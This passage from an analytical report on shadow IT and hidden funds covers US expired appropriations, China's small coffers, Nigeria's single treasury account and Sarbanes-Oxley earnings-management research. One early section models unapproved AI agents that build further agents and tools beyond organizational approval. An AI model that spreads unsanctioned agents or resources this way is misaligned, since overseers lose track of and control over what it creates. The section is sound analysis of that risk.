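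*Going Underground* (Criscuolo, Salter and ter Wal, 2014) studied "bootlegging", in which research staff pursue ideas without formal support from their employer. Staff who did more of it tended to be more innovative. The paper's explanation is that secrecy gives people room to explore and lets them delay judgment of an idea until it is ready.

The benefit was greater in units that were already innovative and where colleagues were bootlegging too. But when the organization was making its research process more formal, people who increased their bootlegging were less likely to innovate. The study can't entirely rule out that talented researchers both bootleg more and invent more. It also concerns research staff, whose job is to invent things, so it is a weak argument for leaving the sampling crews' messaging group alone.

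### Could agents make shadow IT grow by itself?

An employee who starts an unapproved agent may add several unapproved systems, rather than the one added by opening a cloud account, because the agent can write scripts, schedule jobs and install connectors as it works. Canale and Soulis argue that this could change how shadow IT grows, since an agent may also build other agents.

Their model counts the unapproved tools in an organization each month. Without agents, employees add tools at a steady rate, and the organization retires a fixed share of the total, either because someone finds them or because their users abandon them. The total rises until as many tools disappear each month as employees add, and then it levels off. With agents, the tools also create other tools:

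tools next month = (1 − δ + σφ) × tools now + ρ × agent users

Here δ is the share of tools that the organization retires each month, φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, σ is the number of new tools that each of those creates in a month, and ρ is the number that each employee with an agent creates. The total grows exponentially if

σφ > δ

that is, if the tools reproduce faster than the organization retires them.

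Suppose 100 employees all use agents and have 1,000 unapproved tools between them. With Canale and Soulis's illustrative values, the employees create 50 new tools a month and the existing tools create another 100. If the organization retires 15% of its tools each month, it loses 150 and the total stays at 1,000. If it retires only 5%, it loses 50 and the total rises to 1,100. At that lower rate, the number of tools would grow by 5% a month even if the employees stopped making any, doubling about every 14 months.

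Retiring more tools keeps the number of unapproved tools from growing out of control, but the total still stabilizes at 1,000. That is ten times the roughly 100 that the same 100 employees would have had without agents.

Canale and Soulis call this an argument, not a measurement. They don't claim that any organization is above the threshold, and they know of no measurement of σ. They have evidence that agents increasingly act on the world, since tools that change something rather than only read it rose from 27% to 65% of MCP tool use in little more than a year. But actions such as sending an email or editing a file don't create another agent. They add that a real organization would run into limits that the model leaves out, such as computing budgets and the attention of its staff.

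The model also treats δ as independent of how easily people can make tools, which is doubtful. An employee who spends a month building a spreadsheet will probably keep it for years, whereas a script that an agent wrote in a minute may run only once. If agents make tools easier to create and quicker to abandon, σφ and δ would rise together, and the total might never grow rapidly. Many of these scripts would hardly count as off-book resources, since nobody would reuse them, but one that contained a password or a copy of customer data would still matter after everyone had forgotten it.

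A company could estimate σ by counting how many new tools each known unapproved agent creates in a month without being asked. The estimate would apply only to agents that someone had found, and hidden agents might create tools at a different rate.

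## Before and after: closing pools of hidden public money

Nobody can tell how much a control has reduced shadow IT without a reliable count of how much existed before. Money is easier to track because treasuries and banks keep balances that an auditor can compare before and after a reform. In 1990 the US Congress abolished two pools of old spending authority that had grown to tens of billions of dollars. China has repeatedly sent inspectors to look for secret funds in government offices. From 2015 Nigeria replaced thousands of agency bank accounts with a single one.

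### How old money lost its limit

Congress gives a federal agency permission to spend a fixed sum on a stated purpose, usually for one to three years. During that time the agency can sign contracts and place orders, which officials call obligations. After the permission expires, the agency can still pay for what it has already ordered, but it can't order anything new. An official who commits or spends more than Congress appropriated breaks the Antideficiency Act.

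GAO's *Expired Appropriations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how agencies handled expired appropriations from 1956 to 1990. Two years after an appropriation expired, the agency moved its unpaid obligations into an "M account", where they joined unpaid obligations from every earlier year for the same general purpose, such as Air Force aircraft. Money the agency had never committed went into a second pool, the "merged surplus authority". The records no longer showed which year a balance came from. If an old contract cost more than expected, the agency could draw on the surplus to pay the difference.

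Suppose Congress gives an agency $100 million for aircraft in 1980. The agency signs contracts for $96 million and leaves $4 million uncommitted. The aircraft then cost $10 million more than planned:

96 + 10 = 106, which is 6 more than Congress approved

If the bill arrives while the 1980 money still has its own account, the agency can legally pay only $4 million of the $10 million extra cost. If it arrives after the merger, the surplus pool might contain that $4 million and another $50 million left over from earlier years. The agency takes $10 million from the pool, bringing its spending to $106 million. No account shows an overrun, because there is no longer a 1980 total to compare the spending with.

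The pools contained permission to spend, not cash. As GAO's *Lapsed Accounts* (1990) explained, the Treasury had set no money aside and had to find it whenever an agency drew on a balance. When Congress created the pools, GAO had testified that agencies would rarely, if ever, need the surplus. The Defense Department's balances grew as follows (in billions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | M accounts | Merged surplus | Defense budget |
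|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 2.7 | 15.2 | 142.6 |
| 1985 | 6.7 | 19.8 | 286.8 |
| 1990 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 293.0 |

The M accounts grew sevenfold while the budget doubled. GAO attributed this partly to expensive weapons that took longer to build and pay for. The timing fits that explanation. Money for weapons took about five years to reach the pools, so money from the large budgets of the early 1980s would have arrived late in the decade. GAO also found that the armed services had not been checking whether they still owed the money, although their own rules required a check every year.

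An obligation that no contractor would ever claim worked much like a cookie-jar reserve, except that cancelling it freed spending authority for another contract instead of raising profit. The pools were lawful and the services reported their totals, but those totals included debts that nobody owed, and that share was the off-book part.

### Why the services used it

Air Force and Navy requests to use expired money for old contracts rose from 72 in 1985 to 174 in 1989, and the amount rose from $57 million to $560 million. Expired money was attractive partly because Congress watched it less closely. The Defense Department had to notify Congress if it wanted to shift $10 million or more of its current budget to an existing weapons purchase. But until late 1989 the services mostly reported their use of expired money afterwards, without identifying the programme that had received it.

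In the two-channel model, current money was the charged channel and expired money was close to uncharged. Some officials behaved as the model predicts. The Air Force left acceptance tests out of its contracts for four satellites because it was short of current money, then paid about $113 million for the tests from expired appropriations. In a smaller case, it took back money reserved for a contractor's fees, gave it to a classified programme, and later requested $610,000 of expired money to pay the fees. Officials told GAO that this was common practice and made the most of current appropriations, but they denied meaning to supplement their budget.

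GAO found the satellite payment improper. Of the 18 cases it examined, nine were proper, three were improper and six resulted from poor management. It chose the cases by judgement, so these proportions can't be generalized to the 710 requests it had collected.

Congress took notice in 1989, when the Air Force said it planned to spend almost $1 billion of expired money to repair the B-1B bomber's electronic defences. GAO concluded that this was legal, so better enforcement would not have stopped it, and Congress changed the rules.

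### What Congress closed

The 1990 law, Public Law 101-510, made five main changes:

- It cancelled the merged surplus a month after the law took effect.
- It phased out the M accounts by 30 September 1993.
- Agencies had to keep each year's appropriation separate for five years after it expired, then cancel whatever was left.
- Agencies had to pay any later bills from current money, using no more than 1% of the current appropriation and never exceeding the original year's total.
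- The Defense Department had to audit all its M accounts by the end of 1991 and cancel obligations it could not support.

Under these rules, the aircraft programme in the example could never spend more than its $100 million without going back to Congress.

According to GAO's *Financial Management* (1993), the seven agencies with the largest M accounts cancelled $40.5 billion of merged surplus, including $29.3 billion at the Defense Department. The Treasury couldn't give a government-wide total because it had not recorded the amounts for many years. The $40.5 billion was not a saving, since agencies might never have spent most of it.

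In the compulsory audit of the M accounts, the department's inspector general examined a random sample of balances worth $5.2 billion and found that $2.3 billion, or 44%, had no valid support. From this, the inspector general estimated that about $8.0 billion of the $16.1 billion in the accounts covered by the sample was invalid, give or take $2.2 billion. The estimated invalid share was 56% in the Navy, 55% in the Air Force and 27% in the Army.

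Bad bookkeeping could account for much of the $8.0 billion, so it would be wrong to treat the whole sum as a secret reserve. The auditors rejected balances that the department no longer needed, but also balances for which it had lost the paperwork or had paid the bill without recording the payment.

### How the Defense Department kept some of the money

The law let agencies make a last transfer from the surplus to the M accounts to cover old obligations they had not yet recorded. The Defense Department transferred $1.7 billion. Its inspector general found that $849 million of this was not adequately supported, mostly because of a single Air Force transfer of $649 million.

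The Air Force's central records showed $649 million less in unpaid obligations than the records at its bases. Errors had been accumulating for about 30 years, and the Air Force had a month to explain them before the surplus disappeared. It assumed the bases were right and transferred the whole difference, which made the two totals match although it had not explained the difference. Defense officials later conceded that the bases' figures might also be wrong and that probably nobody would ever trace the difference, but they maintained that the full $1.7 billion was valid.

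The department also kept using the M accounts as a reserve. By July 1992 it had released more than $259 million from old obligations and committed it to others, although it had not finished the audit meant to identify what it should cancel. In October 1992 Congress required the department to cancel a dollar for every dollar it reused until the audit was complete.

Some costs moved in the opposite direction, from old appropriations to new ones. In June 1991 the department told the services to use current money to pay for most changes to old contracts. Over ten months, the Air Force charged $46 million this way and the Navy $16 million. The Navy said its old accounts could have covered the cost. An Air Force official acknowledged that the Air Force's old accounts might not have, in which case the policy had concealed an illegal overspend. The department withdrew the policy after GAO asked for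 its legal basis, and Congress later permitted a limited version.

Some of this flexibility had a reasonable justification. Contracts for launching satellites could include bonuses that fell due ten years or more after the award, long after the original appropriation had closed. The government still owed that money, because cancelling an appropriation does not cancel the contract. A law meant to remove false debts from the accounts therefore also removed some real ones for a time. By September 1991 agencies had cancelled about $4 billion of obligations, many of them valid, and their financial reports did not disclose the bills that might still arrive.

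### Old accounts reopened by correction

The law still allowed one kind of change to a closed account. If staff had recorded a payment against the wrong appropriation, they could correct the record even after the correct appropriation had closed. When a correction moves a past payment from an open account to a closed one, it also frees the same amount to spend from the open account.

GAO's *Canceled DOD Appropriations* (2001) describes a $79 million payment that the Defense Department made in February 1999 and charged to research appropriations for 1993 to 1995. That December, staff moved the charge to the 1992 appropriation, which had closed in September 1998. The department could not have used the 1992 money when it made the payment, so moving the charge had the same effect as spending cancelled funds.

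GAO reviewed $2.2 billion of these corrections from fiscal year 2000 and found that the department should not have made $615 million of them:

| Problem | $ million |
|---|---|
| The account had closed before the payment | 107.7 |
| Congress had not yet passed the appropriation | 38.2 |
| The original entry was already right | 364.0 |
| The documents did not support the change | 104.9 |

The total is slightly more than the $560 million that the Air Force and Navy requested from expired accounts in 1989, but only the item in the first row clearly had the effect of spending cancelled money. That item is about a fifth of the 1989 figure, before allowing for inflation, so the total does not show that the old practice had fully returned in another form.

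Some improper corrections required no planning. The Defense Department's software charged the oldest money first unless staff specified otherwise, and it didn't check whether an account had been open on the payment date. The department had known about the missing check since at least 1996. GAO's *Canceled DOD Appropriations* (2002) nevertheless concluded that weak controls had led staff to think it acceptable to use up money in closed accounts.

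The department then upgraded the software and supervised the corrections more closely. In the first half of fiscal year 2002 it made $200 million of corrections to closed accounts, down from $1 billion in the same months a year earlier. Only $253,000 of that was illegal. The date check probably explains much of the improvement, because it blocks the kind of entry that had been illegal. However, GAO had published its critical report only a few months before, which may have made some staff more cautious. The fall in total corrections could also mean that some genuine errors went uncorrected.

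Civil agencies had far less trouble with the same law. Between its passage and September 1999, the Defense Department requested $26 billion in corrections to closed accounts, while all other federal agencies together requested $5 million. Defense is much bigger and has more complicated contracts, but that can't explain a ratio of about 5,000 to 1. Expiry dates work only if the accounting system reliably matches each payment to the right year.

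The law ended the unlimited pool, and the later abuses that GAO measured were smaller than the balances the law had cancelled. Some of the old spending moved to current budgets, and some returned through false corrections. There is no estimate of how much of it stopped.

### China's small coffers

Officials in China call a secret office fund a *xiaojinku*, or "small coffer". The money usually starts out as lawful public income, and the fund becomes illegal when the office keeps it. Gan reports in *Campaign to put an end to 'little coffers' launched* that offices are supposed to hand over fines, administrative fees, project money and profits on state assets to the treasury, but often conceal or divert them. An inspector who looks only at how the office spends its official budget will therefore miss the fund.

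The government ran national campaigns against small coffers in 1989, 1995 and 2009, continued the last of these in 2010, and started another in August 2014. Between April 2009 and August 2010, inspectors found 24,877 coffers containing 12.24 billion yuan, Bandurski reported for the China Media Project, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The average was about 490,000 yuan per coffer, or roughly $73,000.

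These totals leave out whatever the inspectors missed. Another campaign was needed in 2014, which suggests that the earlier ones did not end the practice, though they may have reduced it.

Shine's *China tries again to eliminate 'little coffers'* reported that authorities had referred 322 officials for possible prosecution, about one for every 77 coffers. Others may have faced internal discipline, but the risk of a criminal case was evidently low. The government also warned officials against spending their hidden money "in a blitz" before inspectors arrived. If they did, inspectors would find the coffers empty and the public would get nothing back.

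From 2010 the authorities offered informants 3% to 5% of the money involved, or up to 100,000 yuan. For an average coffer, the percentage reward would be 15,000 to 25,000 yuan. If ten people in an office divided such a coffer equally, each would get 49,000 yuan, so reporting it would pay less than keeping quiet, even without the risk of punishment and the anger of nine colleagues. An eleventh employee who got nothing would have much more reason to claim the reward.

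This fits an observation by the anti-corruption scholar Lin Zhe, whom Bandurski quotes, that in the great majority of cases people reported a coffer only when they felt denied their share. That is an expert's impression rather than a count, but if she is right, inspectors mostly hear about funds whose holders have quarrelled. A coffer that benefits everyone in the office, or that pays for work the budget doesn't cover, could survive repeated campaigns. Higher rewards for reporting would help only if they exceeded what insiders gain by staying silent.

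Recent audits still find similar pools of money, often in subsidiaries. The National Audit Office of China's *中央部门单位2024年度预算执行等情况审计结果*, its audit results on how central departments carried out their 2024 budgets, covers 42 departments and 252 units beneath them. Since 2013, a water research institute had recorded 232 million yuan of income in the books of a company it owned, and about 18 million was left by the end of 2024. The bureau that runs China's import fair had left 22.8 million yuan of income out of its accounts. The Foreign Ministry had sold land rights for 30 million yuan in 2010, and 14 years later the money was still in a subsidiary instead of the treasury.

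The auditors found problems worth 31.5 billion yuan, 88% of that amount in subordinate units, and reported that violations were still shifting from the departments to these units. This looks like displacement from ministries to less closely watched subsidiaries. But the total also includes improper fees, faulty purchasing and other problems unrelated to hidden money, so we can't tell from it how much small-coffer money has moved.

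Correcting these cases is easier than preventing new ones. China Daily's *Over 1t yuan worth of fiscal issues fixed* (2025) reported that authorities had resolved about 98% of the 2,186 problems from the 2024 audit that needed immediate action. Caixin's *China Audit Reveals Billions of Rural Funds Diverted for Local Debt* (2026) reported that the next audit found local governments had diverted nearly 28 billion yuan of farm funds to uses that included repaying debts and covering running costs. Because that money was in the budget, its misuse is evidence of weak control but not of small coffers.

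### One account instead of thousands

A *treasury single account* replaces agencies' separate bank accounts with one account, usually at the central bank. In Nigeria, commercial banks still collect money for government agencies but must pass it to the central bank at the end of each working day. Agencies can keep sub-accounts that show how much of the total each may spend. The treasury can see all the cash, and an agency can't quietly build up a balance at a bank of its choice.

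The main financial benefit comes from combining agencies' balances. Suppose one agency has 40 billion naira sitting in a commercial bank while another has to pay contractors 30 billion. If the treasury can't use the first agency's cash, it has to borrow 30 billion. At 12% interest, that costs 3.6 billion a year, and the lender could be the bank holding the idle money. With a single account, the treasury pays the contractors and still has 10 billion left. The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria's TSA stands out amid IMF, World Bank, EU commendation* describes this kind of needless borrowing as one of the problems the reform solved.

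Nigeria began introducing the system in 2012 and extended it across the federal government in August 2015. According to IFLR's *Nigeria*, the government emptied more than 20,000 commercial bank accounts within six months, which together held 1.2 trillion naira (about $6 billion). The average account held about 60 million naira ($300,000).

China's inspectors found a similar number of funds in 2009 and 2010, but these held less than a third as much money. The comparison is weak evidence of which country hid more, because Nigerian agencies probably held most of their accounts openly, in their own names. The money was off the books mainly from the treasury's point of view. The 1.2 trillion naira measures cash that moved, not stolen money recovered or a gain in revenue.

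Moving so much cash at once also did harm, because banks had relied on government deposits. IFLR reported that interbank lending rates rose by 70%. Capital Economics' *Nigeria* called the reform sensible but blamed poor implementation for an avoidable cash shortage.

The longer-term results are less certain. In Alaran's *10 years after launch, Treasury Single Account reshapes Nigeria's public finance system* (2026), officials and analysts credit the reform with greater transparency and less lost revenue, but some of them have a stake in its reputation. State governments have moved more slowly. According to the World Bank's *Nigeria's Path to Fiscal Transparency and Accountability* (2025), seventeen of the 36 states had more than 80% of their money covered.

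Even at the federal level, closing the old accounts left the record incomplete. Economic Confidential's *World Bank Flags 5,000 TSA Gaps in Nigeria's Fiscal System* quotes an April 2026 World Bank report that found about 5,000 sub-accounts still not fully integrated into the government's consolidated revenue system. The Bank removed the report from its website three days after publishing it, but ICIR's *World Bank withdraws Nigeria development report following controversial 'fuel import' stance* attributes the withdrawal to a dispute over petrol imports, which is no reason to doubt the sub-account figure.

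### Which method reaches which money

The three methods require a controller to know different things, and they leave different gaps.

| Method | What the controller must know | Where money can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the pool | Which year each balance belongs to | In payments charged to the wrong year |
| Hunt for hidden funds | Where to look, or who will talk | In funds whose members all benefit |
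| Centralize the bank account | Which accounts belong to the government | In another body's name, or in cash |

The quickest way to close a pool that the law created is to abolish it. Congress could cancel the surplus without finding out what each dollar was for, so it needed no informants. China could not have abolished its small coffers this way, because they were already illegal.

A single account is better suited to balances that agencies keep at ordinary banks. It keeps working after the first sweep because banks have to pass on new income every day. But it would not by itself have exposed the surplus that California's parks department hid, because that money was already in the state treasury. It would also miss income that a Chinese institute records in its subsidiary's books. A government that centralizes its accounts therefore still needs inspectors to look for such money, although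 they should have fewer places to search.

The Air Force rushed through its $649 million transfer because it was about to lose the surplus, and Chinese officials had an incentive to empty their coffers before an inspection. Freezing balances on the day a government announces a reform would leave holders less time to move the money. A freeze could also delay legitimate payments, so the government would need a quick way to release money for bills that an agency can document.

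The American evidence is the most informative of the three, because auditors returned several times over a decade and checked individual transactions. China's campaigns produced counts of detected funds, and Nigeria's figure comes from the first six months. None of the three reforms had a randomly chosen comparison group. Nigeria's states could provide a rough substitute, since they have adopted the single account at different speeds. But better-run states may have adopted it sooner, and they would probably have lost less money even without it.

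## Before and after: tighter accounting rules for companies

Researchers can't see companies' cookie-jar reserves in bank balances, so to find out whether tighter rules worked, they have to estimate *earnings management*, the use of accounting choices or business decisions to move reported profit towards a target. They estimate it from figures that every listed company publishes.

### Profit that did not arrive as cash

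The usual starting point is *accruals*, the part of a year's profit that cash did not match:

total accruals = profit − cash flow from operations

The pump maker's $7 million warranty entry therefore lowers its accruals by $7 million. Most accruals are legitimate. For example, a company that sells on credit records revenue before the customer pays, and depreciation lowers a company's profit years after it bought a machine.

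The *modified Jones model* separates ordinary accruals from the rest by comparing companies in the same industry. For each industry and year, researchers fit this equation:

TA ÷ A = k₁ × (1 ÷ A) + k₂ × (ΔREV ÷ A) + k₃ × (PPE ÷ A) + error

TA is total accruals, A is the company's assets at the start of the year, ΔREV is its growth in revenue, and PPE is the original cost of its property, plant and equipment. The k₂ term allows for the stock and unpaid bills that come with growth, and the k₃ term allows for depreciation. The researchers then use the fitted values of k to work out each company's expected accruals:

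expected accruals ÷ A = k₁ × (1 ÷ A) + k₂ × ((ΔREV − ΔAR) ÷ A) + k₃ × (PPE ÷ A)

ΔAR is the growth in customers' unpaid bills. The model is called "modified" because researchers subtract ΔAR, which they do because managers can inflate revenue by recording credit sales too early. Researchers then subtract expected accruals from the company's actual accruals. They call the difference *discretionary accruals* and take it as a sign of earnings management.

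Suppose the pump maker has assets of $1,000 million and plant that cost $500 million. Its revenue grew by $80 million, of which customers still owe $30 million. If the industry's values of k are 5, 0.1 and −0.08, then

expected accruals ÷ A = 0.005 + 0.005 − 0.04 = −0.03, or −$30 million

The company reports a profit of $110 million and a cash flow of $143 million, so its actual accruals are −$33 million. The discretionary part is −$3 million, the amount by which the finance director padded the warranty reserve.

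Nobody could pick out that $3 million in real data. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007), the best-known study of the subject, found that median discretionary accruals, ignoring the sign, were 6% of assets. For a company as big as the pump maker, that is $60 million, twenty times the padding. The method can detect a change in the average across thousands of companies, but it can't detect one company's reserve.

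An honest company can also have a large residual if its year was unusual. Suppose a flood destroys one of the pump maker's factories, and the company writes off $150 million of machinery. No cash leaves the business, and its competitors have no such loss, so the equation does not predict the write-off. The residual is −15% of assets even though every entry is correct. Cohen and colleagues checked the accounts of 12 companies with residuals above 15%. More than half had large write-offs and restructuring charges, and the others had merger costs and fast growth in inventory and unpaid bills.

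The measure picks up some real misconduct, since all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals of the time scored in the top tenth. But the top tenth contains about 460 companies a year. Crews and Wilson, in *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, count 24 major American accounting scandals in 2002, so most high-scoring companies were probably not frauds. The measure can also miss misconduct. If every pump maker inflates its accruals as sales grow, the equation will count the inflation as normal.

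### Managing the business to manage the profit

Managers can also reach a profit target without changing an accounting estimate. They can cut research or advertising, offer discounts to bring next year's sales forward, or make more goods than they can sell. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) defined this *real earnings management* as departing from normal business practice mainly to meet an earnings threshold.

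Overproduction works because accountants spread a factory's fixed costs over everything it makes. Suppose the pump maker's factory has fixed costs of $10 million, each pump costs another $50 to make, and customers will buy 100,000 pumps:

| Pumps made | Cost per pump | Recorded cost of the pumps sold | Spent on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $150 | $15 million | $15 million |
| 125,000 | $130 | $13 million | $16.25 million |

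Making 25,000 pumps that nobody wants costs the company an extra $1.25 million but raises its reported profit by $2 million. The accounts carry $3.25 million of production cost as stock until the company sells the pumps or writes them off.

To measure such behaviour, researchers predict three figures from a company's sales, again by industry and year:

- *Production costs* are the cost of goods sold plus the change in stock. Overproduction and discounts make them unusually high for the level of sales.
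- *Discretionary spending* covers research, advertising, and selling and administrative costs. Cuts make it unusually low.
- *Cash flow from operations* falls with discounts and overproduction but rises when managers cut spending, so it is harder to interpret.

These measures have the same weakness as discretionary accruals. A company may cut research because a project failed, or build up inventory because it expects a strike.

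Managers may turn to real earnings management when tighter rules make it harder to manipulate the accounts. An auditor can reject the pump maker's warranty estimate but has little authority to tell it how many pumps to make. Real earnings management does not create an off-book resource, because the accounts correctly show that the company spent less on research. In a survey by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, quoted by Cohen and colleagues, 80% of financial executives said they would cut discretionary spending to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even at a small cost to the company's value.

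### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after the collapse of Enron and a run of other scandals. American companies had had a legal duty to maintain accounting controls since 1977. The new Act made particular people answerable for them:

- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial statements, and those who knowingly file false ones face much heavier penalties.
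- Under Section 404, managers must assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting and publish the result.
- An outside auditor must test those controls and report on whether they work, which is known as *attestation*.
- The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years.

The Act also limited the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audited and created a board to inspect audit firms. Section 404 was postponed several times for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from attestation.

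The exemption may soon become much wider. In May 2026, the SEC proposed a change that would free about 81% of the domestic companies it analysed from attestation, according to a letter to the agency from the law professor Georgiev (2026). He opposes the proposal in its current form. Accounting firms have a more direct interest because they could lose more than $400 million in fees, as Umesh (2026) reported in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*.

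### The best-known claim of displacement

In the two-channel model, the Act raised the penalty for misleading estimates but left business decisions unpenalized. Cohen and colleagues tested whether managers had switched from misleading estimates to business decisions. Their final paper, published in 2008, used 87,217 annual reports from 8,157 non-financial companies, covering 1987 to 2005.

Discretionary accruals, ignoring the sign, had been growing slowly since 1987. They were higher than this trend by 2.7% of assets in the scandal years of 2000 and 2001, and lower by 1.5% from 2002 to 2005. A combined measure of real earnings management had been drifting down, but was above its own trend after the Act. The same pattern appeared among companies that had only just reached a target and were therefore more likely to have managed their earnings:

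| Companies that only just | Discretionary accruals, before → after (% of assets) | Combined real measure, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided a loss | 7.3 → 5.2 | −0.114 → 0.010 |
| Matched or beat last year's profit | 4.8 → 2.9 | −0.103 → 0.004 |
| Met or beat analysts' forecasts | 3.2 → 2.4 | −0.087 → −0.034 |

But the combined measure is hard to interpret. Cohen and colleagues put production costs, discretionary spending and cash flow on a common scale and added them without reversing any signs, so overproduction raises the total but cutting research lowers it. The total was already 0.033 above trend in 2000 and 2001, compared with 0.041 after the Act. Part of that early rise came from companies spending more than expected on research, advertising and administration, which is the opposite of real earnings management.

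The separate figures are better evidence, because both differ from trend in the direction displacement would move them. After the Act, production costs were above trend by 3.2% of assets, and discretionary spending was below trend by 1.1%.

Cohen and colleagues did not attribute the fall in accruals to the Act alone. Investors and auditors had become more vigilant, and executives had seen their peers disgraced. Stock options, which reward executives for a high share price, had also fallen from their 2001 peak of about 45% of executives' pay. Once the researchers accounted for pay, accruals in the scandal years no longer looked unusually high. The researchers also could not tell whether total earnings management had risen or fallen.

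### Studies with a comparison group

The $75 million threshold offers a better test of the Act than a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the Act's effects from those of everything else that happened in 2002. Companies just above the threshold had to comply with Section 404, while similar companies just below it could wait. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, found that the requirement made reported earnings more conservative. It also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

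*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that some companies near the threshold avoided the rule by temporarily lowering their market value in the quarters that determined whether it applied. They did this partly by managing their earnings downward. This probably didn't create Iliev's result, because it would have lowered accruals among the companies that escaped the rule, whereas he found lower accruals among those that had to comply.

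The SEC's reviews provide a more direct test of displacement. When its staff question a company's accounts, they send a comment letter, and executives have to justify their choices in writing. *The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) compared companies in the two years before and after such a letter with similar companies that had not received one. Among the recipients, accrual management fell and real earnings management rose. This happened after the Act, so the scandals of 2002 cannot explain it. However, the SEC did not choose the recipients at random, and matching them with similar companies can only account for differences that the researchers could measure.

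### What the replications found

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the study by Cohen and colleagues with other samples, definitions and later years. They supported many of its conclusions but had "mixed success" in reproducing its results. Whether accrual management fell and real management rose depended on some of their research choices. Companies' tendency to use less of one when they used more of the other was also weaker after the Act, when displacement should have been strongest.

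In *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, Wilson looked only at companies that narrowly beat or missed a target. Those that beat their profit targets relied more on real earnings management after the Act, but their use of accruals did not change. If he is right, real earnings management supplemented accruals at these companies instead of replacing them.

The most serious challenge is the finding in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* (Espahbodi et al., 2021) that real earnings management fell in the first years after the Act and stayed lower. The study covers 1996 to 2018, excluding the scandal years. Accrual management also fell at first but later returned to its old level. That return depends partly on the study's statistical adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, accrual management was still significantly lower in the long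 run.

Espahbodi and colleagues reached a different result from Cohen and colleagues because they predicted companies' normal figures differently. They added five variables to their predictions, including the company's size, its future sales and the previous year's value of the predicted figure. Without these variables, their combined measures of earnings management rose after the Act, much as earlier studies had found.

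These variables are useful because a fast-growing drug company spends more on research than an old one with the same sales, and researchers using a cruder model would misread the difference. But if the pump maker overproduces every year, including last year's production costs makes this year's overproduction look normal, so it disappears from the results. Espahbodi and colleagues acknowledge that their model might overcorrect in this way. Published accounts alone can't show which model is right, because they don't record why managers made 125,000 pumps.

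Accruals may also have fallen less than they appeared to. Crews and Wilson describe work by Kama and Melumad suggesting that companies began turning accruals into cash to disguise them. The pump maker could do this by selling its customers' unpaid bills to a bank, which would make doubtful sales look paid for. Crews and Wilson also cite a study by Cazier and co-authors whose subject is closer to cookie-jar reserves than that of most of this research. It found that the Act had no significant effect on managers' use of income tax reserves to influence reported profit.

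Accrual management probably fell for several years after 2002. Studies with different samples and models found this, and the threshold evidence suggests that Section 404 contributed. Whether the fall lasted is much less certain. Companies plausibly shifted to real earnings management, and the comment letters are the best evidence that they did. But nobody has shown how large the shift was across all companies, or how much real earnings management replaced each dollar of accrual management, so the research can't establish whether investors ended up with more honest figures.

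### A rule aimed at one kind of reserve

Companies often built up excess reserves through restructuring charges. Suppose the pump maker plans to close two factories over three years. Redundancy pay and other costs will come to $20 million, but the finance director records $30 million at once, in a year that is already bad. Investors tend to forgive one terrible year, and she has $10 million to release into later profits.

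The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, tried to stop this in 2002 with Statement 146. As the CFA Institute (2016) explains, companies may record restructuring charges only after they have identified and valued the assets and liabilities involved. The pump maker would therefore record the $20 million in stages, as it came to owe the money, and would have no early estimate to inflate. However, investors would have to wait longer to see the full cost in the accounts. IAS 37, the international standard on provisions, similarly bars a company from recording a restructuring provision until it has a detailed formal plan and has either started to carry it out or announced its main features to those affected.

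Statement 146 applied to restructurings that began after 31 December 2002, five months after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The timing is another problem for studies of the Act. Large restructuring charges produce large discretionary accruals, so some of the fall in accruals after 2002 may have come from Statement 146, a much narrower rule.

The evidence on Statement 146 is indirect. Before 2003, investors could earn unusually high returns by trading on companies' accruals, which suggests that other investors were misreading the accruals. *Restructuring Charges, FAS 146, and the Accrual Anomaly* found that companies with high restructuring charges contributed to these returns, but stopped doing so after the rule changed. This is consistent with the charges becoming more reliable, but investors may instead have become better at interpreting them.

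An earlier round of rules shows more clearly what companies did. In *Accounting Discretion*, Bens and Johnston (2009) compared three periods: 1989 to 1992, when companies had almost no guidance on restructuring charges; 1995 and 1996, when the FASB had standardized the accounting and the SEC was watching closely; and 2001, when the rules were the same but the SEC was probably paying less attention. They predicted each company's charge from its performance and the state of the economy, and treated the unpredicted part as excess.

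Excess charges shrank after the FASB tightened its rules, whether or not SEC scrutiny was high. In the early period, these charges had been larger at companies with a reason to make a bad year look worse and at companies that later reversed the charge to raise profit. That pattern weakened only while SEC scrutiny was high. The accounting rule reduced how much managers could put aside, but apparently only the threat of inspection stopped them from using what remained as a reserve.

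## Bans, fines and approved alternatives: what reduced shadow IT

Accounting regulators can write rules for figures that every listed company publishes, but an IT department has to find a hidden system before it can act, and then it still has to decide how to respond.

Suppose the water company's IT department discovers the spreadsheet that flags unsafe readings. The department can shut the spreadsheet down, replace it with an official system, take it over, or let the laboratory keep running it openly. A study of 27 shadow systems at German and Swiss organizations, which Canale and Soulis cite, found examples of all four. The researchers drew on 35 interviews, mostly from 2015 and 2016.

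| Outcome | Systems | Typical state of the system | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased out | 4 | Technical and staffing problems | Few users, unimportant task |
| Replaced | 11 | Technical and staffing problems | Few users, task still needed |
| Taken over by IT | 4 | Sound | Many users, important task, strict IT policies |
| Left with the business unit | 8 | Sound | Important task, relaxed IT policies |

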